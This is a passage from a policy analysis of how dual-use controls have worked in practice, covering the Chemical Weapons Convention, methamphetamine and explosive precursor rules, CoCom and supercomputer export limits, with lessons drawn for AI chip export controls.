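Routine inspections have also become rarer. The OPCW carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019 and about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its head warned in March 2026 that rising costs and worsening security might prevent it from carrying out the 2026 plan. In 2025, late payments from members had forced the organisation to draw €3 million from its reserves. Britain wants to return to 241 inspections a year, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). Even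 at that rate, the average site would be inspected once every 21 years.

### Why chemical companies backed the treaty

The convention's light duties help to explain why the American chemical industry lobbied for it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 percent of the country's capacity for basic chemicals, had worked on the text with successive administrations. It helped to draft the reporting forms, inspection procedures and trade-secret protections, and then tested them. The day before the Senate hearing of 15 April 1997, its board wrote in a signed letter that the benefits "far outweigh the costs", without giving a figure for either. Fred Webber, the association's president, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that only about 200 American facilities would face both reporting and inspection, and that most belonged to its members.

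Most other companies had even smaller duties. FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a White House fact sheet, says about 1,800 of the 2,000 affected companies would only have to tick a box showing how much they produced. The Commerce Department's form for them was three pages long.

Companies also stood to lose sales if their governments stayed out of the treaty. Members would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, a penalty the United States had insisted on. The association estimated that $600 million a year in sales would be at risk. According to the Congressional Record (1997), the heads of 53 chemical companies warned in 1996 that failure to ratify could jeopardise the industry's status as the world's preferred supplier.

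The estimated loss was only about 1 percent of the industry's $60 billion in exports. At a profit margin of 10 percent, that would have reduced profits by $60 million a year. Kevin Kearns of the United States Business and Industrial Council, which opposed the treaty, thought the treaty would cost companies and taxpayers between $50 million and $200 million. If he was right, the profit on the threatened sales might not have covered that cost, and the industry's reputation must also have mattered. But avoiding the trade penalty was reason enough for the industry to support the treaty if, as the association said, the duties were manageable.

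*The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, suggested instead that the association's motive was to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber told senators he was outraged by such charges and said the industry had long supported strict export controls. The Commerce Department official in charge of those controls added that the treaty would not force the United States to relax them.

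Several companies objected at the hearing. Their cost estimates varied widely:

- Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, guessed that an inspection could cost up to $50,000.
- Sterling Chemicals expected to spend at least $200,000 to $300,000 preparing for and managing one. (Another Sterling executive had just signed the association's letter in favour.)
- Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner, put the cost of compliance at up to $500,000 a year for three refineries.

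Some of the fear came from misunderstanding. The refiner listed seven chemicals it thought it would have to report, including chlorine, ammonia and sulphuric acid, but none is on the convention's schedules. Wayne Spears, who made plastic pipe fittings, said he would postpone an expansion that would have created 200 to 300 jobs. He admitted he did not know what he would have to report, and Biden had already told the committee that plastics companies would face no obligations.

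Dixie had a better objection. Ralph Johnson, its vice-president for environmental affairs, said the form was no great burden, but that a foreign inspector who watched a reactor would learn the temperatures, pressures and catalysts that kept the company in business. Large makers of standard chemicals had less to lose, because anyone could license their processes. This explains better than size alone why the big companies supported the treaty and some small specialists didn't. Officials replied that they would agree with each company in advance on what inspectors could see. Biden added that at most 20 such American plants would be visited each year. There were about 1,800 of them, so each would get at most one visit every 90 years on average.

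The US Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, by 74 votes to 26. The chemical industry had concentrated interests, as a chipmaker does, but they favoured the control, partly because so few of its customers wanted to make weapons. Its experience is therefore a poor guide to how a seller will react when the forbidden buyers are a large part of its market.

### Chlorine

Negotiators left chlorine off the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules because it was too widely used. It fits the Schedule 3 criteria well, since armies have used it as a weapon and industry makes it in enormous quantities. But waterworks also disinfect drinking water with it, and manufacturers need it for bleach, PVC and many other products. A plant that makes only chlorine doesn't have to declare itself under the convention's fourth group, which covers unscheduled organic chemicals, because chlorine isn't organic.

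Syria joined the convention in October 2013, and the OPCW oversaw the removal and destruction of more than 1,300 tons of declared chemical agents. The government could still obtain chlorine. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. In January 2026 they attributed another cylinder attack to forces under the air force's control. That attack injured 35 people at Kafr Zeita in 2016.

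No accounting system could have detected this from missing chlorine. If a cylinder holds 100 kilograms and the world makes 50 million tonnes a year, one cylinder holds two billionths of annual production. Even within a single country, that amount would be far smaller than ordinary errors in the records.

Adding chlorine to Schedule 3 would not have helped much. Makers would have had to declare, but waterworks and other users would not, and the Syrian government, which was responsible for the declarations, had already lied in earlier ones. By March 2026 the OPCW had resolved only 7 of the 26 gaps it had found in Syria's declarations, and the rest involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared.

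Attackers have also obtained scheduled chemicals. OPCW investigators found that Islamic State fired sulphur mustard, a Schedule 1 agent, at the Syrian town of Marea in 2015. So chlorine's huge market made chlorine attacks easy, but it doesn't explain every failure of supply controls in Syria.

The treaty still covered chlorine through the general purpose criterion, which made the attacks unlawful and gave investigators grounds to name those responsible. The naming came years too late for the people in Douma, though it may have made other governments more reluctant to copy the method.

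### Control without denial

The convention has lasted almost thirty years, has 193 members and has overseen the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Those weapons belonged to governments that had agreed to give them up, so their destruction shows that disarmament can work when governments agree on it, but does not show that inspectors can stop diversion from a large market.

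The convention still restricts access to chemicals where lawful demand is small. Each member may make no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes, and may not sell them to non-members. Schedule 2 is the most encouraging case, because its chemicals have real commercial uses and the convention still requires inspections roughly every five years and bans sales to non-members. But by definition, these chemicals don't have large markets. The convention denies Schedule 3 chemicals to hardly anyone, because members' companies can buy what they like, and so can non-members if they provide a certificate.

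Declarations still do some good. A government that wants to use a declared plant to make weapons has to lie on its forms every year, hide the work from staff and visitors, and accept a small risk that an inspector will arrive. That may deter a government that cares about its reputation, but it won't stop a determined one, as Syria showed.

Under the political model, a chemical control should remain law while small quantities leak through it, and the convention fits that prediction well. The convention shows what industry was willing to support when the market was large. It doesn't show that market size alone forces a government to give up denial, because inspectors could visit 374 Schedule 3 sites far more often if members paid for it. A chip rule modelled on Schedule 3 would require Nvidia to report how many chips it made and leave Chinese companies free to buy them.

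## Natural experiments: restrictions on drug and explosive precursors

Governments have restricted sales of drug precursors far more strictly than sales of phosgene. The rules took effect at different times in different places, so economists can compare markets with and without them. The main American examples concern ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, the methamphetamine precursors in cold medicines. After officials shut down two large suppliers in 1995, amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, but returned almost to their earlier level within eighteen months. Later limits on pharmacy sales closed many home laboratories without making methamphetamine scarcer, apparently because Mexican producers replaced the lost supply.

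### How the comparisons work

Suppose police in one state find an average of 20 methamphetamine laboratories a month before a rule takes effect and 12 a month afterwards. The rule may have caused the fall, or laboratories may have been closing everywhere. If police in a similar state without the rule found 20 a month and then 17 over the same period, the first state's number would probably have fallen by three anyway, so the estimated effect of the rule is a fall of five a month. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

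The method assumes that both states would have followed the same trend if neither had adopted the rule. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the two states followed the same trend beforehand. The estimate is also wrong if the rule affects the neighboring state. If five methamphetamine cooks move across the border, the number of labs found falls by five in one state and rises by five in the other, so the estimated effect is a reduction of ten labs even though nobody has stopped cooking.

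Police also count only the laboratories they find. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) gives the example of a rule that halves the number of laboratories but makes police 10 percent more likely to find each remaining one. The number found then falls by only 45 percent.

When a rule covers a whole country, researchers have no unaffected region for comparison, so they look for a sudden break in the figures. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found such breaks in most of the Czech data series they examined around the time the country tightened its precursor rules. These breaks alone can't show that the rules caused the changes.

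### The supplier shutdown of 1995

In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors American methamphetamine makers used. A 1993 law had ended a record-keeping exemption for distributors of plain ephedrine products and let the DEA revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what followed:

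| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

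Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. There was no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

Few supply controls have had such a large effect so quickly. This one did because traffickers depended on the two companies that the DEA closed. If two hundred distributors had shared the same sales, closing two would have achieved very little. The size of the lawful market doesn't explain the effect, since Americans presumably wanted about as much cold medicine in June 1995 as they had in April.

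The price rise is less certain than the fall in admissions. *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003) found no increase in 1995 in a government price series. Noisy quarterly data could partly hide a four-month spike, but a tripling should have left some trace. The paper did find a fall in positive drug tests among arrested people that year. In San Diego, for instance, the share of arrested men who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41 percent in 1994 to 29 percent in 1996.

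### Federal ephedrine rules and their exemptions

Cunningham and Liu (2003) looked at four federal precursor rules and found that three of them led to sharp falls in methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in western states. The fourth had no such effect. Reuter and Caulkins, two drug-policy researchers, compared these results with other figures:

| | 1989 rule | 1995 rule | 1997 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
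| Methamphetamine hospital admissions, western states | −35% (California only) | −48% to −71% | −38% to −61% |
| Emergency-department mentions of methamphetamine, whole country | −40% | −31% | −33% |
| Emergency-department mentions of other drugs, whole country | −25% | +6% | +4% |
| Deaths involving methamphetamine, six cities | +9% | −4% | −23% |

The 1989 result looks doubtful because emergency visits involving other drugs fell as well. Colombia and the United States had just begun a crackdown on cocaine, and whatever reduced visits for heroin and marijuana may also have reduced those for methamphetamine. The 1995 result is more reliable, but the longer trend hardly changed. Treatment admissions for methamphetamine rose from 14,000 in 1992 to 66,000 in 2000, with only a brief dip in 1996.

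Cunningham and Liu noted that the effects had almost disappeared within 6 to 24 months. Reuter and Caulkins point out that a rule's value therefore depends on the total harm it prevents over time, not on the size of the first drop. If admissions fall by 50 percent and recover steadily over 18 months, the rule prevents four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. If the paperwork continues for ten years, that benefit comes with ten years of costs to lawful sellers and buyers, which nobody had measured.

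Lawful demand affected these rules mainly through their exemptions. Congress regulated bulk powder in 1988, but not tablets. In 1993 it covered ephedrine tablets, and in 1996 it restricted large sales of other medicines that contained the precursors, but exempted blister packs. In 2000 it lowered the sales limit to 9 grams and kept the exemption. According to Dobkin and colleagues, producers switched after each law to a source that was still unregulated, and many American laboratories ended up using ordinary cold tablets.

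The DEA had wanted much tighter control from the start. But *Unnecessary Epidemic*, a newspaper series in The Oregonian, reports that lawmakers were reluctant to interfere with legitimate trade and said the agency had no proof that its approach would work. This is good evidence that a large lawful market can weaken a control. The exemptions spared shoppers and drug companies some trouble, but traffickers could see from them what to buy next.

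### Pharmacy limits and Mexican imports

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much cold medicine a customer could buy. Most also made buyers show identification, and shops had to keep the tablets out of reach. A federal law imposed similar limits nationwide from 2006. Because the states acted in different months, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states with a rule to states that did not yet have one.

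Police found about 5 fewer laboratories a month in a typical state, a 36 percent fall from an average of about 14. Production capacity fell by only about 26 percent, because the fall among the largest laboratories was smaller and not statistically significant. The effect on drug users seems to have been small. The price stayed at around $49 a gram, purity rose slightly if it changed at all, and positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients did not fall. The workplace tests ended in April 2006, so they provide little evidence about states that acted late. *Are methamphetamine precursor control laws effective tools to fight the methamphetamine epidemic?* (2011) also found less domestic production, with some evidence of lower prices and higher purity.

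Imports probably explain the difference. The DEA estimated from seizures that 53 percent of methamphetamine in the United States in 2004 had probably come from Mexico. If domestic laboratories made the other 47 percent and lost 26 percent of their capacity, total supply would have fallen by about 12 percent. Mexican producers could have replaced the loss by sending about a quarter more, and the DEA reported rising imports at the time.

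Medical Xpress (2010) reports a more hopeful conclusion from a hospital study in Oregon, whose lead researcher linked the state's limits to a decrease in methamphetamine use and related medical problems. But a study of one hospital can't easily separate the effect of the state's rule from a national decline, so the comparison across states is more convincing.

Even the fall in laboratories did not last. Police reported more than 24,000 laboratories, dump sites and equipment seizures in 2004, and the number fell until 2007, then rose again. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the US Congress's audit office, attributes the rise mainly to two changes. Cooks had learned to make small batches in a plastic bottle, and they had begun to recruit groups of "smurfs", who each bought the legal maximum at several shops. A box that cost $7 or less could resell for $30 to $100. Mexico's restrictions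 on precursor imports in 2008 and 2009 also encouraged American cooks to start again.

Smurfing is the order-splitting that the screening model predicts. Many states now have an electronic system that blocks purchases over the limit, but it can't distinguish a smurf who stays under the limit from a customer with a cold. In Tennessee, the system blocked only 2 percent of attempted purchases in 2012, according to the Tennessee Comptroller (2014). GAO found that electronic tracking helped police build cases but had not reduced the number of laboratories. Drug manufacturers pay for the system, which lets them keep selling the tablets without a prescription.

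### Requiring a prescription

Oregon began requiring prescriptions for pseudoephedrine in July 2006, and Mississippi followed in July 2010. Reported methamphetamine lab incidents fell from 632 in 2004 to 11 in 2011 in Oregon, and from 960 in 2009 to 321 in 2011 in Mississippi, according to GAO figures in Safety News Alert's *Would prescription-only pseudoephedrine cut down on meth use?*.

Most of Oregon's fall came too early for the prescription rule to have caused it, since the number was already down to 232 in 2005. It fell another 95 percent by 2011, but it also fell 94 percent over the same period in Washington, which required no prescription. Cunningham, Callaghan and colleagues (2012), in *Changing over-the-counter ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products to prescription only*, found no significant effect in Oregon because so few laboratories were left to close. GAO's statistical model,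 however, linked the rule to a fall of more than 90 percent after adjusting for other factors, an estimate that is hard to believe given the similar fall in Washington.

The evidence for Mississippi's rule is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that it cut laboratory seizures by about 29 a month, or 50 percent, with no comparable fall nearby. GAO did find falls of more than half in most neighbouring states between 2009 and 2011, but the DEA's money for cleaning up laboratories ran out for much of 2011, which gave police less reason to report them. This affects Cunningham's 2012 study less because its data ended in early 2011.

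Some cooks bought the tablets in other states. People with Mississippi identification made more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states that tracked sales, though some of these buyers were surely treating colds. Arkansas and Alabama responded with laws that stopped most Mississippians from buying the tablets there without a prescription.

The rule's effect on people with colds is harder to measure. Mississippi pharmacies sold or dispensed about 749,000 packs in 2009 and 191,000 in 2011, a fall of 74 percent. The true fall was probably larger, because the sales figures leave out Walmart. The Tan Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013) reports that a study backed by the drug industry had predicted that a prescription rule would cut use by 83 percent and leave about 60 million people without treatment. But some of Mississippi's lost customers were presumably smurfs,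 who bought packs for meth makers, and others had crossed the state border to buy them.

Patients didn't switch to phenylephrine, the main substitute on open shelves. Its sales fell by 4 percent. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration concluded in 2023 that phenylephrine doesn't work as a decongestant at the usual oral dose, so patients may have been right not to switch. GAO could not quantify the loss to consumers. Pharmacy regulators in both states reported few or no complaints, and some patients could get a prescription by telephone.

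Closing home laboratories helps even if people use just as much of the drug, because the laboratories catch fire and poison the houses around them. Mississippi officials reported that the number of children they found endangered by drugs fell by 81 percent in the rule's first year.

Both states nevertheless dropped their rules. Mississippi repealed its rule in 2021 and returned to sales limits and electronic tracking. The CHPA (2021), the manufacturers' trade association, called the change "a major victory for consumer health". Oregon's Senate voted 27 to 2 for a similar change that June, according to KOIN, and it took effect in January 2022. By then methamphetamine production had moved from home laboratories to Mexico, according to the Hermiston Herald's *Bill erasing requirement for pseudoephedrine prescription passes House*. Cold sufferers and drug companies had always disliked the rule,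 and the shift to imports left it with fewer defenders.

### Precursors with almost no lawful buyers

Low lawful demand is not enough to make a control work, because traffickers can switch to other chemicals, including ones that nobody else wants. After Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine, producers there turned to an older recipe that starts from a chemical called P2P. Governments already controlled P2P, so traffickers in several countries began to use "designer precursors". These are close chemical relatives that traffickers can turn into a controlled precursor but that no list yet covers.

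Governments put one of these, APAAN, under international control in 2014, and added two related chemicals, APAA in 2019 and MAPA in 2020. INCB says that APAA and MAPA have no known legitimate use, so a ban on either takes no medicine from patients and costs lawful companies nothing. A ban is also politically easy because no trade association defends the product.

The bans may well have stopped traffickers from using those chemicals, but traffickers switched to others. In 2024 governments controlled 16 more precursors of amphetamine-type drugs, according to INCB (2025). These came in two families of closely related chemicals, so that a chemist could no longer avoid the controls by slightly changing one molecule. This is a sensible response, but it works only until someone finds a useful chemical outside those families. A definition broad enough to prevent that might start to cover chemicals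 that lawful laboratories need.

In the same year's reports, INCB said that the illicit synthetic drug market in East and South-East Asia was still growing. The market might have grown faster without the bans, and there is no region without them for comparison. Still, the growing supply of the final drug makes it hard to argue that removing lawful demand is enough, as do the large seizures of ANPP, the fentanyl precursor with almost no lawful trade.

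The best recent success also involved a fentanyl precursor. In March 2025 authorities used INCB's notification system to stop three tons of 1-boc-4-piperidone, which governments had brought under control only a year earlier. Mishra (2026), reporting on INCB's latest annual report, says that traffickers could have made 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl from it, or 700 million to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses. But this shipment went through a channel that governments were monitoring, and the buyer may since have found another supplier.

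### Ammonium nitrate in America and Europe

Farmers use ammonium nitrate as fertilizer, and mining companies use it to blast rock. It was also the main explosive in the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. In December 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate its sale, with a final rule due a year later, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Long Awaited Ammonium Nitrate Security Regulations Announced*.

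DHS published a draft rule, *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011), almost three years after that deadline. Every buyer and seller would have to register, and officials would check each name against a terrorist watchlist. Sellers would check a registration number and photo identification at each sale and keep records for two years. The government published a technical study for comment in 2019 but has never issued a final rule. CISA, the DHS agency now in charge, still calls the programme "proposed" on its page *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*.

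The European Union took a simpler approach. It restricted sales in 2010 and tightened the rules in 2021. Shops may not sell the public any product in which ammonium nitrate supplies 16 percent or more nitrogen by weight, which is about 46 percent ammonium nitrate. Farmers and other professionals may still buy it, but sellers must check what business the buyer is in and report suspicious orders.

Farm demand explains the American failure poorly. European farmers rely on ammonium nitrate more than American farmers do, so if farm demand were the obstacle, Europe should have found it harder to act. The American fertiliser industry also supported the 2007 law, perhaps because the law was mild. A press report from the time, *Ammonium Nitrate Fertilizer Regulation*, says the law left the United States with weaker controls than Britain, Germany, Australia and many other countries. Farm interests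 may therefore have helped to shape the law, but there is little sign that they stopped DHS from carrying it out.

The design of the two rules explains more. Gardeners need very little concentrated ammonium nitrate, so Europe could ban sales to them at little cost and leave the large farm market mostly alone. The American draft would have registered and screened every buyer, including farmers, to find a handful of bombers. As in the screening model, checking everyone is the most expensive way to run a control when nearly all buyers are honest. Bombers can also use other chemicals, and a 2017 study by the US National Academies ranked many of them by priority. An official might reasonably ask why farmers should register for one chemical on a long list. Bureaucratic delay probably also played a part.

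A bomber could exploit Europe's exemption for professionals by posing as one. Anders Breivik, who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011, bought tonnes of fertiliser through a farm business he had set up. Bombings are too rare to measure how many the European rule has prevented, so the comparison shows which rule was easier to adopt but is much weaker evidence of which one works.

### Traffickers and governments as buyers

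A large lawful market made lawmakers less willing to restrict cold medicine, but the availability of substitutes better explains why the restrictions lost their effect. Drug producers could find another supplier within months, and customers could buy from another country. Substitution also happens with designer precursors, which have almost no lawful market.

Those recovery times do not apply directly to governments that want nuclear bombs or AI chips. A trafficker can change recipes far more quickly than a government can build an enrichment plant, and uranium and plutonium have no easy replacement. A government that loses access to the best AI chips may need many years to build factories that can make equivalent ones. A chip control could therefore last much longer than eighteen months, even though the lawful market is enormous.

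On the other hand, governments have advantages that traffickers lack. They can subsidise a substitute that loses money for a decade, and they can protect smugglers at home. If the price triples, drug users may stop buying, but a government that wants a weapon may pay it. Delay is also less useful against a weapons programme. Eighteen months with fewer overdoses is a lasting benefit for the people who survive, but a bomb programme that starts eighteen months late can still produce a bomb.

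## Historical comparisons: weapons treaties, Cold War embargoes and computers

When governments have negotiated limits on weapons, wide civilian use of a technology has mattered less than whether outsiders could tell its military version from its civilian one. Computers were widely sold, and a weapons laboratory could use the same machine as a weather office. The US government raised its export limit on computers almost a thousandfold in ten years.

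### Agreements on 24 weapons technologies

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from firearms to cyber weapons. The two political scientists graded each technology high or low on two features:

- Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It is high if the military version looks different, comes from a different production line, sits in different places and takes a long time to make from the civilian one.
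- Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses score high.

Governments need inspections to catch cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, but if the technology is widely used, those inspections also expose other secrets. If two countries banned armed drones, for example, inspectors would have to visit ordinary drone factories to check that none made armed ones. There they could learn the weak points of the country's surveillance drones, which factories to bomb in a war, and how a commercial company designs its power systems. An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns much less about the rest of a country's forces, because countries keep nuclear work apart from everything else.

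Combining the two features gives four zones. Five of the technologies changed enough over time to count twice, so there are 29 episodes. The last column counts any agreement, however weak.

| Zone | Easy to tell apart? | Widely used? | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive zone | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| Disclosure constraint | Yes | Yes | 16 | 16 |
| Detection constraint | No | No | 6 | 3 |
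| Dead zone | No | Yes | 5 | 1 |

The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance. Under the detection constraint, governments agreed to limit nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not early firearms, early long-range rockets or hypersonic vehicles. Vaynman and Volpe treat the firearms and hypersonic cases as neutral for their theory because governments had other reasons not to want limits. They also treat three of the 16 agreements under the disclosure constraint as neutral because the victors in a war imposed them on the losers.

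Wide use alone did not prevent agreement. Totalling the rows shows that governments agreed on some limit in 17 of the 21 episodes with widely used technologies, compared with 5 of the 8 with niche ones. They agreed in all 18 episodes where the military version was easy to recognise, but in only 4 of the 11 where it was not. When governments signed the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, for example, merchant shipping was an enormous business, but battleships had heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carried. Governments could therefore limit battleships without any right to inspect each other's shipyards.

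Wide lawful use may still weaken a control when the lawful and banned versions of a technology look alike. Anti-satellite weapons provide the best evidence, because the same two governments negotiated before and after the technology changed. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The ban had no provisions for inspection, because American intelligence could tell what Soviet satellites were for.

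During the 1970s, satellites began to serve ordinary military units, shipping companies and surveyors. Spacecraft also became able to dock with satellites, and so to repair or sabotage them. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. Talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed in inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

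Bad relations can't fully explain those failures, because the two governments signed missile treaties in 1979 and 1987. But satellites became harder to tell apart and more widely used at about the same time, so the case can't show how much wide use contributed.

### Where nuclear technology, chemicals and AI fit

Vaynman and Volpe place nuclear technology under the detection constraint. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to see inside. Governments accepted inspections because they risked revealing little beyond their nuclear programmes. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but the only secrets they mentioned were nuclear.

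Chemicals are in the same zone, even though the chemical industry supplies almost every other industry. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the narrow role armies gave chemical weapons. But they give biotechnology since 1953 the same ratings, niche in the armed forces and widespread in the civilian economy, and place it in the dead zone.

This inconsistency matters because there are so few cases. If chemicals were placed in the dead zone, governments would have reached agreement in 2 of 6 episodes there and 2 of 5 under the detection constraint, so wide use would seem to make almost no difference. If biotechnology were instead moved from the dead zone to the detection constraint, the figures would be 0 of 4 and 4 of 7, which would strongly support the theory. We therefore can't tell from these data whether a large civilian industry makes agreement harder.

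Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". Inspectors might have to study a system's inner workings to learn whether it had a military purpose, and governments would fear that this would reveal how their other systems worked. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how countries use AI instead of what they possess, although other countries could then respond only after the damage was done.

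This forecast is about treaties on military AI. It applies less well to chips, because counting the chips in a data centre reveals much less than reading the code they run. A government that controls exports can also refuse a sale without inspecting anything in the buyer's country.

In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as widely used and hard to separate into military and civilian uses. They leave both out of their 24 technologies because neither is a weapon in itself. They also say that there have been no international agreements, "or even serious considerations", to limit the technologies they excluded. This is wrong about computers, because the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports of supercomputers, and a larger group of Western governments had long restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc. Vaynman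 and Volpe can't discount these agreements for being export controls, because they count the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of suppliers, as an arms control agreement.

The data have other limits as evidence about lawful demand. Vaynman and Volpe did the grading themselves, though they published their criteria. The data measure how many uses a technology has rather than how much of it people buy. They also record whether governments reached an agreement, not whether it lasted, so the 1922 naval treaty counts as an agreement even though Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

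### CoCom's growing lists

An embargo by suppliers avoids the inspection problem, because the target doesn't have to agree to anything. CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, ran the longest one. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it from 1949 to 1994 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Members met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods and could block one another's sales. CoCom was never based on a treaty, partly because some members did not want to publicize that they were discriminating against Soviet trade.

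CoCom's members lost few customers to the embargo. Trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, was at most 10 percent of their total trade (Lind and Mastanduno 2025, *Hard Then, Harder Now*). Under the political model, a control like this should meet weak opposition, and CoCom did last for 45 years. But its lists of restricted goods grew, some of those goods got through anyway, and its members quarrelled.

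Lind and Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth, give several reasons why the lists grew. A modern army draws on the whole economy, so it is hard to say which goods are civilian. In 1976 an American report argued that knowing how to make a product mattered more than the product itself. The Defense Department then drew up a list of critical technologies in 15 broad areas, including computer networks, software and sensors. It is harder for officials to check who benefits from knowing how to build trucks than to check whether a truck is going to an army base.

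American presidents also used the controls to punish the Soviet Union for unrelated behaviour, such as putting a dissident on trial. Companies complained of "light switch" diplomacy because they could not tell which contracts the government would let them fulfil.

Members of Congress added to the pressure by publicising cases in which trade had helped the Soviet army. In 1979, for example, trucks from a Soviet factory that used Western equipment carried troops into Afghanistan. Officials learned that it was safer to restrict too much than too little. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

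Governments therefore partly choose the size of the lawful market under a control. When officials add an item to the list, they also have to check all its honest buyers, even if the market for it hasn't grown. The present chip rules began with a narrow set of products and could expand in a similar way.

### Leaks and quarrels among the allies

CoCom let members ask for exceptions, and by the 1970s it was granting thousands a year. Under one, an American company sold the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, and the bearings probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had about 1,000 agents stealing foreign technology by the early 1980s. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that intelligence operations accounted for about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

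Some companies broke the embargo. The Japanese manufacturer Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which a shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment despite the embargo. Refusing again would have cost Toshiba money without denying the Soviet navy anything. The size of the world market for milling machines had little to do with this leak.

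The United States responded to leaks and disagreements by trying to apply its rules to foreign companies. After the Polish government declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration extended its sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister, said the policy was causing layoffs. European governments told their companies to ignore the American embargo and fulfil their contracts. The Soviet Union was a minor customer for Europe as a whole but a major one for the companies involved. The ratio of lawful to illicit demand can therefore be very high across an economy but low for the firms that lobby.

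American firms also complained. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, which argues against the controls, cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that the American system cost exporters $9.3 billion a year.

### Did CoCom delay the Soviet Union?

Lind and Mastanduno are pessimistic about CoCom, but they also report evidence in its favor. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export controls and so had an obvious interest in defending them, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later estimated that the lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by the mid-1980s.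 These estimates are hard to reconcile, so none of them is strong evidence.

Controls on large computers seem to have worked better. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, called the controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations" and found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired a powerful Western computer and put it to use.

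Lind and Mastanduno answer that the Soviet economy did more damage than the embargo did. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing new technology put those quotas at risk. By the time a plant had copied a Western design, the West had moved on to newer ones. This convincingly explains why stolen technology did so little good. But delays caused by the embargo would have made copying even less worthwhile, so both explanations can be true. We cannot observe the Cold War without CoCom, and the evidence shows at most that the embargo probably slowed the Soviet Union by some years in a few fields.

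### Rising limits on computer exports

Until the 1990s the world had only a few supercomputers, and American firms made almost all of them. The United States and Japan, the two main producers, could together control the trade. Officials measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence for machines above a certain limit.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, describes how the limit rose. From 1995 the government sorted countries into four tiers. The later figures in the table are for the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

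| Date announced | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 for civilian buyers; 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers; 6,500 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

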